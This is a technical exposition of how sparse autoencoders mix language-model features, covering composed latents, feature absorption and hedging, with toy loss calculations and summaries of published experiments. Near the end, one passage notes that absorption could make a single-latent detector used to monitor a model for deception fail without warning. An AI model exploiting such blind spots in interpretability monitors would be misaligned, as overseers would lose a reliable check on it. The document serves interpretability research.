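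- **Only f₁ present, probability p₁₀.** The second latent stays off and nothing changes.

The average change in the loss is

½(1 − λ)p₀₁θ² − λ(1 − λ)p₁₁θ

The saving is proportional to θ and the cost to θ², so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss if the features ever fire together. The expression is lowest at

θ ≈ λ p₁₁/p₀₁

With λ = 0.1, p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₀₁ = 0.15, the angle between the atom and its feature is 0.033 radians, or 1.9°, so their cosine is still 0.999.

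The formula holds for small angles. The next table compares it with the exact minimum at λ = 0.1, with d₁ still fixed.

| p₁₁/p₀₁ | Tilt from the formula | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.9° | 1.9° |
| 1 | 5.7° | 5.3° |
| 3 | 17° | 15° |
| 9 | 52° | 43.5° |

The last row corresponds to the pair in the first section that fired together on 9% of inputs and each fired alone on 1%. The second atom ends up almost exactly halfway between the features, and the first latent does not fire when both are present. The second latent is therefore a composed latent, even though the SAE had enough latents to represent the features separately. As p₀₁ approaches zero, the angle given by the formula keeps growing and the formula stops being useful. At zero, the second feature never fires without the first.

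The ratio p₁₁/p₀₁ is the odds that f₁ fires when f₂ does. It can be the same whether or not the features are correlated. For example, if f₁ fires on a quarter of all inputs independently of f₂, the ratio is 1/3 and the best tilt is also 1.9°. The L1 penalty makes the atom's direction depend on how often the features fire together, but not on whether they do so more often than chance.

In experiments with weak penalties, too, correlation alone does little harm. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with two latents on two perpendicular features, with p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₀₁ = 0.075. It recovered both features, as did another SAE trained on a pair that fired together less often than chance. For the first pair, which was positively correlated, the L1 coefficient was 0.001 in a loss without the factor ½, equivalent to λ = 0.0005 here. At that λ the formula predicts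 a tilt of only 0.02°, far too small to see in a plot of cosines, so the experiment doesn't test what happens under a strong penalty.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar result for 50 features in 100 dimensions with randomly chosen correlations. The SAE learned the true features when its L0 matched the true average of 11 active features per input.

These calculations describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. In 3,500 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, though 1,100 had too few latents to do so, and no SAE contained a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. The result was similar when all the features fired independently. With 256 latents and λ = 0.01, half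 the features had no atom with a cosine above about 0.58, and the latents were active 15 times as often as the features.

The failure also occurs with independent features, so co-firing can't explain it. Overlap in direction may be part of the cause, because about eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions. Even the true atoms would give a false activation on more than half of such inputs, by the same rough calculation used for random dictionaries in the previous section. Plascencia does not establish how much the encoder, the number of features and the optimiser each contribute.

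### A toy model that produced pairs

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each input combined one of two features, x₁ or x₂, with one of two others, y₁ or y₂. We can think of x as a colour and y as a shape. All four pairs were equally likely.

They first trained a small network to compress these inputs into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one line, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The SAEs then had to find four directions in this plane. The design is unusually favourable to composed latents because it has as many pairs as features, so an SAE can represent every pair without extra latents. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features but 100 pairs.

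In one version, the two features in an input always had the same strength. In five runs with the same settings, the SAEs mostly learned pairs, and only one run found any true feature. Anders and colleagues then varied the learning rate and λ, each by a factor of 100. Only one combination produced an SAE that mostly found the true features. Many of the other SAEs didn't find clean pairs either, and Till pointed out in a comment that they had not reached the minimum of their loss.

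The SAEs learned the pairs more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently, which surprised Anders and colleagues. Some runs found the true features, but other runs with the same settings learned pairs and reached a lower loss.

The L1 penalty favours pairs in both versions. A commenter on the post calculated that if both features have strength A, the activations add up to 2A with the true features and √2A with pairs. Pairs therefore lower the penalty by 29%. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average sum is 1 with the true features and 0.943 with pairs, so pairs lower the penalty by only 6%. This smaller advantage makes the cleaner result for independent strengths harder to explain.

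### Could the SAE have known?

Another commenter on the post argued that learning pairs was not a failure. The SAE receives points in a plane, with no record of the axes used to generate them. The four directions it found describe the plane as well as the original four. Evan Anders, the first author, agreed that a different basis could have generated the same data, but thought the problem would matter in a language model. If an SAE had latents for "the" in several contexts, there might be no obvious way to recover "the" itself.

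The objection is convincing when the two strengths are always equal. Every point then lies on one of two perpendicular diagonals, as if the network had four features along the diagonals and only one could be present at a time. No method can tell from the points alone which description is correct.

It is less convincing for independent strengths, because the points fill a square, which doesn't look the same from every direction. Coordinates along the original axes are independent, whereas a point far out along one diagonal must be close to zero along the other. A method that searches for independent coordinates could therefore find the original axes. The prior behind the L1 penalty also treats activations as independent, but its exponential shape doesn't fit strengths that are uniform between 0 and 1, and the codes with the smallest L1 norm use the diagonals.

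*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes finding the code for a known dictionary from finding the dictionary itself. The classical results it cites guarantee recovery of the dictionary only when the data are both sparse and diverse enough. Data in which every input contains a colour and a shape lack some of that diversity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes identifiability, or whether the data determine a unique answer, as "a stubborn issue" for SAEs.

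Anders and colleagues added diversity by letting 75% of inputs contain only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but not reliably, and they concluded that the L1 penalty can produce composed features even when the true features often appear alone. However, pairs no longer have the lower penalty in this data. For independent, uniform strengths, the average sum of activations is 0.625 with the true features and 0.766 with pairs, because a pair-based dictionary needs two latents to represent a single feature. The true features have the lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain only one feature, or about 59% if the strengths are always equal. A lower penalty for pairs therefore doesn't explain why some SAEs still learned them at 75%. Those SAEs had probably become stuck during training.

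### Latents made of other latents

The evidence about composed latents in language models is indirect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes. They illustrated what they expected with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with six latents can represent each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A larger SAE with nine latents can represent each combination with its own latent, so a blue square activates only one, but then no latent represents blue.

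"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports an experiment that moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has. A cosine similarity of 0.7 with the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was a useful dividing line, with duplicates tending to fall above it.

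Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, so the extra width partly captured new information, as competition between latents would suggest. The other latents resembled ones in the smallest SAE, and some resembled several at once, as a composed latent would. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents with their counterparts from a larger SAE, L0 fell on average and reconstruction improved.

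They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one of the larger SAEs. It had 2,304 latents and represented each atom with about four of them. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". They tested such decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of an atom's parts and asking it to choose the atom from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

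The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the atoms. By a rough calculation, the best four atoms from a random dictionary of that size would explain only about 5% of a random direction, so the atoms share components. But this doesn't prove that the Einstein latent is just a combination of features such as science and Germany. The language model may have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with theirs, as related words shared directions in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE didn't explain could include a part specific to Einstein or be approximation error.

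Leask and colleagues attribute the composed latents to the sparsity penalty, but varying the width of an SAE doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A better test would also vary the penalty coefficient λ at a fixed width and check whether composed latents become more common as λ increases.

The same ambiguity applies to feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an SAE with 512 latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, one latent responded to "the" mainly in complex analysis and another mainly in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model has many specific features, which a small SAE summarises. Till suggested instead that the model has features for "the" and for each subject, and that a large SAE learns their combinations. Both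 accounts predict clusters of similar atoms that become more specific as the SAE gets wider.

### When splitting would be the mistake

A latent that combines two directions is only a failure if the directions represent separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied representations that may have no meaningful one-dimensional parts. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups that meet either of these conditions:

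- The groups are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that don't occur together, at least one of which uses only one of the groups, as with dog breeds that each have their own axis.

If no rotation and shift does this, the feature is irreducible.

In the version of Anders and colleagues' experiment with equal strengths, the points divide into two cases along the diagonals, so the pairs found by the SAEs are a valid decomposition under this definition. When the strengths are independent, the original axes are the valid decomposition, and the L1 penalty leads to the wrong one.

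The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other however we rotate the axes, so there is no reason to give each its own latent. An L1 penalty favours many atoms spread around the circle, because each point is then close to one of them, whereas most points would need both coordinate latents. As with the varying mixtures of f₁ and f₂, going from four evenly spaced atoms to eight removes about four fifths of the avoidable penalty.

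Engels and colleagues used this effect to search for multi-dimensional features. They grouped atoms with high cosine similarity, reconstructed activations using one group at a time, and examined the resulting points. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century arranged in circles. Even after they rotated the two weekday coordinates to make them as independent as possible, each carried about 0.95 bits of information about the other. Real data never fit the definition perfectly, so they ranked 1,000 groups by how irreducible each appeared, and all three circles were in the top 28.

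They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Changing only the position on the circle in an early layer, while setting the rest of the activation vector to its average, affected the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a circle in the activations does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

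The experiments also suggest that positions between the days are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. An SAE with one latent per weekday would label the seven days correctly but represent these intermediate times as mixtures of two neighbouring days. Replacing the seven latents with two for the circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates would be worse, since neither coordinate means anything alone. The group of latents was more informative than any single one. Engels and colleagues used the plane spanned by Mistral's weekday group to change the model's answers, and it worked nearly as well as a plane fitted directly to the activations.

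"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the paper's method misses them. The paper's definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical, so a set of points can meet it whether or not the model uses those points as a unit.

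## When one feature implies another

In the previous section, inputs containing only the second feature limited how far the L1 penalty tilted that feature's atom towards the first. If the second feature implies the first, no input contains the second alone, and even a very weak penalty favours a dictionary in which the latent for the first, more general feature stays off whenever the second, more specific one is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

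### "Short" and "starts with S"

Their example is the word "short". Suppose a language model has one feature for tokens that start with S, f₁, and another for the word "short", f₂. The second implies the first. Let the two directions be perpendicular and both strengths be 1. An SAE with two latents can represent these features in two ways:

| Dictionary | Latent | Encoder detects | Decoder writes |
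|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | General | starts with S | f₁ |
| Separate | Specific | "short" | f₂ |
| Absorbed | General | starts with S, but is not "short" | f₁ |
| Absorbed | Specific | "short" | f₁ and f₂ together |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. On the token "short", the dictionary with separate latents uses two activations of 1, while the absorbed dictionary uses one activation of √2.

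In the paper's toy data, the general feature fires on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05, p₁₀ = 0.20 and p₀₁ = 0. With atoms of length 1, the average sum of activations is

- 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30 for the separate latents;
- 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 = 0.271 for the absorbed ones.

The correct dictionary therefore loses on the training objective itself. Shrinkage doesn't change the result. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.0285 for the separate latents and 0.0258 for the absorbed ones, and the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss at every λ below 1. (At λ = 1, features of strength 1 no longer activate their own latents.)

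The absorbed dictionary always uses one atom that points along x, so its activations add up to the length of x. No dictionary of any size can reconstruct x exactly with a smaller sum. Adding a third latent therefore can't lower the L1 penalty, and widening the SAE doesn't restore the general latent's missing activations.

An appendix to *A is for Absorption* proves that the penalty falls steadily on the way from one dictionary to the other. The proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The encoder vectors are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂, and the atoms are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁. There are two cases to check:

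- If only the general feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁.
- If both are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the average sum of activations is p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ), which falls as δ grows. Gradient descent can therefore move from the separate dictionary to the absorbed one without raising the loss. The proof doesn't fix the length of the atoms, so the second atom grows to √2 and the average sum at full absorption is 0.25. If we keep its length at 1, that average is 0.271, and the activations for "short" add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum also falls steadily, from 2 to √2, so the conclusion still holds.

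### Absorption in small trained SAEs

In the previous section's toy experiment, four perpendicular features fired independently in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAE recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature fire only when the first did, kept its rate at 5% of inputs, and changed nothing else.

The SAE learned the absorbed dictionary. The general latent's atom still matched its feature perfectly, so comparing only that atom with the true direction would not have revealed the absorption. But the latent's encoder vector now had a negative component along the specific feature, which switched the latent off when both features were present. The specific latent's atom combined the two features. The other two latents, whose features remained independent, were unaffected.

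The L1 penalty was as weak as in the independent version. In the earlier experiment, the SAE recovered two correlated features under a weak penalty, but each of those features sometimes fired alone.

In a second version, the strength of the general feature varied slightly from input to input. A specific latent that writes both features in a fixed ratio can't match every such input, and the general latent made up the difference:

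| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In the second row, the specific latent has an activation of 1.27. If its atom has length 1 and this activation supplies the whole specific feature, it also supplies about 0.78 of the general feature. The general latent adds the remaining 0.22. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The general latent still fires on many of these inputs, but so weakly that a reader might think the feature is almost absent.

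They also tested an imperfect hierarchy, in which the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present, which implies that the specific atom had tilted by about 18°. By the tilt formula in the previous section, a tilt that large would require a λ of roughly 0.02, over a thousand times the strength used in the main experiment. Either this version used a stronger penalty or training stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

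### Feature splitting and absorption

If several specific features imply the same general one, the latent for each specific feature can absorb the general one. Suppose "dog" fires on 25% of inputs and each dog is one of five equally common breeds. With separate latents for "dog" and the five breeds, the activations add up to 0.50 on average. If each breed's latent also writes the "dog" direction, the sum falls to 0.354 and the "dog" latent never fires. The SAE has then split the general feature into its parts, as wide SAEs split "the" into separate latents for different branches of mathematics.

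In absorption, only some of the parts have their own latents. If there is a latent for Labradors but none for the other breeds, the "dog" latent fires on every dog except Labradors. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the other categories". Splitting is easier to interpret because the five breed latents together still identify every dog, and each one matches its label. After absorption, a latent looks like a dog detector but has exceptions that are missing from its label.

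Dorrell studies the L1 objective without an encoder and derives conditions that every local minimum must meet. (The loss is twice the one used here, so λ means the same.) For a pair of latents i and j, the condition uses the quantity

uⱼ = zⱼ / (average of zⱼ) − 1

which is −1 when latent j is off and positive when it is more active than average. At a local minimum, the negative of the cosine between the two atoms must lie between the smallest and largest values of uⱼ on inputs where latent i is off.

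If "starts with S" and "short" have separate latents, with "starts with S" as latent i, then the "short" latent is off whenever latent i is off, so uⱼ is always −1. A local minimum would require the cosine between the two atoms to be 1, which would make them identical. Separate latents for a general feature and a specific one therefore can't be a local minimum, whatever the angle between them. After absorption, the "short" latent is often active while the "starts with S" latent is off, and uⱼ ranges from −1 to 19. The cosine between the atoms is 0.71, and −0.71 is within this range.

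Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of English web text used for training, Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents, but violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent that normally responds to occasional French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

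A few inputs where the specific latent fires strongly without the general one are enough to pass the test, so the result shows that strict implications between latents were absent, but looser hierarchies could remain. We also can't infer much about the language model from the lack of hierarchies in an SAE's latents, since the L1 objective would remove them in any case.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects absorption with partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the loss. It proves that hierarchical features make activation patterns with absorption possible. This suggests that training could also get stuck in such a pattern, but the lower L1 penalty more directly explains why absorption is so common.

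### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a general feature whose correct values they know. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They prompted the language model Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that detects a property along one direction in the activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, for the latents that best matched each probe. The SAEs they studied had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

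No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the best latent for a letter fired mostly on words that start with that letter, but it missed many of them. In SAEs with many active latents, it fired on most of those words but also on words that start with other letters.

In one SAE from layer 3, with an average of 59 active latents, latent 6510 responds to words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but it stays off for "short", although the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But the latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the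 "starts with S" direction.

A small cosine could be a coincidence, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from what latent 1085 writes and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model's answer depended on the part of the atom that encodes the first letter, and the rest of what the latent writes about "short" could not replace it.

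### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this test into a metric that they could apply to hundreds of SAEs. For each letter, it works as follows:

1. Find the main latents. A classifier starts with the single best latent and adds others as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all these latents are off, although the probe identifies the letter correctly.
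3. For these words, estimate the effect of removing each latent on the model's answer.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. If a letter has more than 200 candidate words, the metric uses a random sample of 200.

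The first step prevents feature splitting from counting as absorption. For example, one SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Using both raised the F1 score considerably, so the metric counts both as main latents for the letter.

Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, with higher rates in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The calculation would lead us to expect the effect of width, because a wider SAE has room for more latents that represent single words, and each can absorb the first letter of its word.

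The rates are probably underestimates, because the metric doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents together absorb a word's first letter. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it answers, so removing latents at the word itself no longer has an effect.

Another version of the metric avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction instead of removing latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this approach for first letters and extends it to families of related concepts. It reports a score for full absorption and a fractional score that includes partial absorption.

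The two scores can differ greatly. In the second row of the toy table above, the general latent supplied 22% of its feature and the specific latent 78%. Fractional absorption is then 0.78, but a metric that requires the general latent to be off would give a score of zero, because that latent is still active. The projection is also weaker evidence about the model, because a latent can write along the probe's direction without later layers using the result.

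### Counting active latents instead

Replacing the L1 penalty with a count of active latents (L0) doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. On the word "short", absorption reduces this count from 2 to 1. Averaged over the toy data, it reduces L0 by 17%, from 0.30 to 0.25, and the L1 penalty by 10%.

In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, absorption occurred in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in the L1 SAEs they trained on two other small language models and the TopK SAEs they trained on one of them.

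*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders from a single procedure by changing only the penalty. The three encoders treat the size of an activation differently, but all favour a code that uses fewer latents.

With TopK, absorption helps only if the limit on active latents is tight. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 perpendicular features, with an average of two active latents per input. The general feature fired on 40% of inputs, the specific one on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. An average of 2.14 features fired per input, so representing each with its own latent would slightly exceed the limit. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, and the SAE did learn the absorbed dictionary. With an average of three active latents, absorption would have helped little.

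### When a shared direction replaces the specific features

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when absorption becomes worthwhile, but they use "absorption" to mean that a general latent replaces the specific ones. For example, an SAE might represent "apple", "banana" and "pear" with a single latent for fruit, and so lose the differences between them. In the example of "short", by contrast, the specific latent remains and the general latent loses some of its activations.

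Their artificial data contain a general direction v and K specific features. Each specific feature has the direction v + αrᵢ, where the vectors rᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to v and to each other. The number α determines how much the specific features differ. If k of them are present, the input is k times v plus α times the sum of their rᵢ. The loss is the squared error, without the factor ½, plus λ for each active latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compare two ways to represent this input:

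- One latent for each specific feature gives no error and costs λk.
- A single latent along v misses all the differences, which gives an error of α²k, and costs λ.

The single latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25 and three features present, the threshold is 0.375. At λ = 0.5, three separate latents cost 1.5 and the shared latent costs 1.25. At λ = 0.3, the costs are 0.9 and 1.05, so the separate latents win. (With the factor ½ in the loss, the threshold would be half as large.)

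The formula doesn't apply to an L1 penalty, because a shared latent must be three times as active to represent three features. With α² = 0.25 and atoms of length 1, the activations add up to 3.35 for the separate latents and 3 for the shared one. In the loss used here, sharing lowers the penalty by only 0.35λ but adds 0.375 to the reconstruction error. Ignoring shrinkage, sharing lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.06, however many features are present. An L1 penalty is therefore much less likely to cause this kind of merging than a penalty on the number of active latents, although both favour absorbing "starts with S" into "short".

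Zhang, Yuan and colleagues checked their threshold for 30 combinations of K and α², and the prediction was within 5.3% in every case. But this check compared the losses of the two representations directly, without training an SAE. When they trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, the change occurred close to the predicted point in 12. In the other four, which all had 16 specific features, the SAEs learned a mixture of general and specific atoms.

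The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, along with families of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that records which words are kinds of others. They had specified in advance that the threshold and their measure of absorption should have a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They traced much of this to the measure, which depended on family size.

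They then used the same families to develop a measure that compares how well the SAE's atoms match the general direction with how well they match the specific ones. On new families, with family size controlled for, this measure correlated with the threshold at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Randomly assembled families didn't reproduce these results.

The new families make it less likely that the correlations are accidental, but the test covers only one model and one collection of SAEs, and it uses a different general direction at each layer. TopK also has no λ to compare with the threshold. The measure describes the directions of atoms, so it doesn't establish that one latent has replaced several others. In a separate experiment, adding the general directions to the model's activations changed its answers by the same amount as adding the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues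 therefore claim an effect only for the family of directions as a whole.

### Does absorption follow the hierarchy?

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question whether hierarchy explains the first-letter results. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they found the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only about 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Its feature seems closer to "b near the start of a word or part of a word" than to "starts with b".

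The latents that absorb a letter also fired on tokens that don't start with it. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 words, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st". The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Overall, about half the tokens that activated absorbing latents started with another letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that overlap between the features a model has learned can cause absorption even when none of them implies another.

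They also report that 99.99% of the absorbing latents are neither more general nor more specific than the latent they absorb from. This is weaker evidence for their view, because absorption produces the same result. Once the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short", neither latent's set of tokens contains the other's, even if the underlying features form a perfect hierarchy. The tokens that start with other letters are harder to reconcile with the simple account, because they make p₀₁ about as large as p₁₁. For a perpendicular pair with these frequencies, a weak L1 penalty would cause almost no tilt. The true features may overlap in direction, or the SAE may have combined several specific features in one latent.

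This does not undermine the measurement of absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues estimated its rate without a probe, and their estimates correlated strongly with the original metric (0.975). The rate barely correlated with the total number of words the main latent missed (0.15), but it correlated strongly with the number of missed words on which another latent fired instead (0.95). They also confirmed that absorption depends on sparsity. As the average number of active latents rose, the probability that the general latent fired alongside the specific one increased from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99.

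In TopK SAEs, they found that the general latent often has a positive pre-activation on the words it misses, but stays off because other latents have larger ones. In the toy SAE, by contrast, the encoder itself had learned to exclude the specific feature. Some of the missing activations in TopK SAEs might therefore be recoverable from the pre-activations, without training a new SAE.

The harm from absorption depends on how the latents are used. The specific latent still writes the general feature's direction, so the information isn't lost and a method that uses the whole reconstruction is unaffected. But a method that relies on one latent can fail without warning. Chanin and colleagues give the example of monitoring a model for bias or deception, where a detector with unknown exceptions would be a serious problem.

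They also tried to change the model's spelling by switching off the latent for a word's first letter and switching on the one for another letter. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain the failures, since switching off the "starts with S" latent does nothing for a word where it is already off.

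## Mixing caused by too few latents or too few active ones

Absorption and composed latents lower the sparsity penalty, but an SAE can also mix features when there is no penalty. If it has fewer latents than there are features, or activates fewer latents than there are features present, its reconstruction leaves some features out. Adding a little of a missing feature's direction to the atoms of related features reduces the squared error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging. Because hedging comes from reducing the reconstruction error, weakening the L1 penalty does not prevent it. Strengthening the penalty helps in only some cases.

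### One latent for two features

Take an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature fires alone on 30% of inputs, both fire on 10%, and neither fires on the rest. Without a penalty, the best activation is the reading a = d·x, and the squared error that remains is ‖x‖² − a². The best atom is therefore the one with the largest average squared reading, dᵀMd, where M is the average of xxᵀ:

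M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]

The diagonal entries of M are the probabilities that each feature fires, and the off-diagonal entry is the probability that both fire. The best atom is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. It contains about 0.30 parts f₂ to one part f₁ and lies 16.8° from f₁.

| Atom | Loss, f₁ alone | Loss, both features | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
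| Mixed | 0.042 | 0.223 | 0.035 |

The mixed atom makes a small error on the common inputs but greatly reduces the error on the rare ones, which lowers the average loss by 30%. If the frequencies are swapped, so that the features fire together on 30% of inputs, the best atom contains 0.85 parts f₂ to one part f₁.

An L1 penalty doesn't correct the mixed atom. With the lowest-loss code for each input, the best angle in the first case rises from 16.8° to 17.2° at λ = 0.1 and to 20.6° at λ = 0.5. Shrinkage removes a larger share of the reading when f₁ is alone, so inputs with both features have more influence on the atom. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of frequencies and also found the minimum at a mixture, with or without a penalty.

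### Independent, hierarchical and correlated features

They then trained SAEs with one latent on two features in a 50-dimensional space, using four setups. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs in every setup, but the way the second feature's frequency depended on the first differed between them. These SAEs also had a decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction, which changes the calculation.

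Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 when f₁ fires and 0 otherwise. Let b be the component of the bias along f₂, and w that of the atom. The reconstruction then contains b of f₂ when the latent is off and b + w when it is on. The squared error is smallest if these equal the average value of f₂ in each case:

b = P(f₂ | not f₁)

w = P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)

So the atom includes some of f₂ whenever the probability of f₂ depends on f₁. The table compares this calculation with what the SAEs learned.

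| Relation | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ given not f₁) | w | Learned component of f₂ | Does a stronger L1 penalty remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None | Nothing to remove |
| f₂ implies f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive | Yes, in the case tested |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative | No |

For independent features, the latent matched f₁ and the bias contained f₂ with a coefficient of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. Chanin and colleagues compare the bias to a feature that is always on. Such a feature is active whenever any other feature is, so the bias includes part of any feature that has no latent.

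In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine with f₂ in both the encoder and the decoder was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁, close to the ratio of 0.24 from the eigenvector calculation for these frequencies. A stronger penalty doesn't help because f₂ fires only when f₁ does, so adding f₂ to the encoder vector never switches the latent on for an extra input.

When the features are positively correlated, f₂ sometimes fires alone, and an encoder vector that contains f₂ can then switch the latent on unnecessarily. The latent was mixed with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 (λ = 0.0005 here) and clean with a coefficient of 0.1 (λ = 0.05). The penalty discourages the extra activations, which explains why it would remove f₂ from the encoder. It is less clear why the decoder became clean too, because by the formula above, a small amount of f₂ in the atom would still reduce the error. When the features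 are negatively correlated, the encoder's component of f₂ is negative and can only lower the latent's activation, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

The SAE separated the features in both correlated pairs when it had two latents, even with the weak penalty. This is good evidence that the shortage of latents caused the mixing. A second latent doesn't separate the features in the hierarchical pair, because absorption then becomes possible.

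### Hedging and absorption compared

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty or limit |
| Latents | One feature has no latent | Both features have latents |
| Relation required | Correlation, positive or negative, or implication | Implication |
| Effect on the general latent | The specific feature enters its encoder and decoder alike | The encoder excludes the specific feature, and the decoder stays clean |
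| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |

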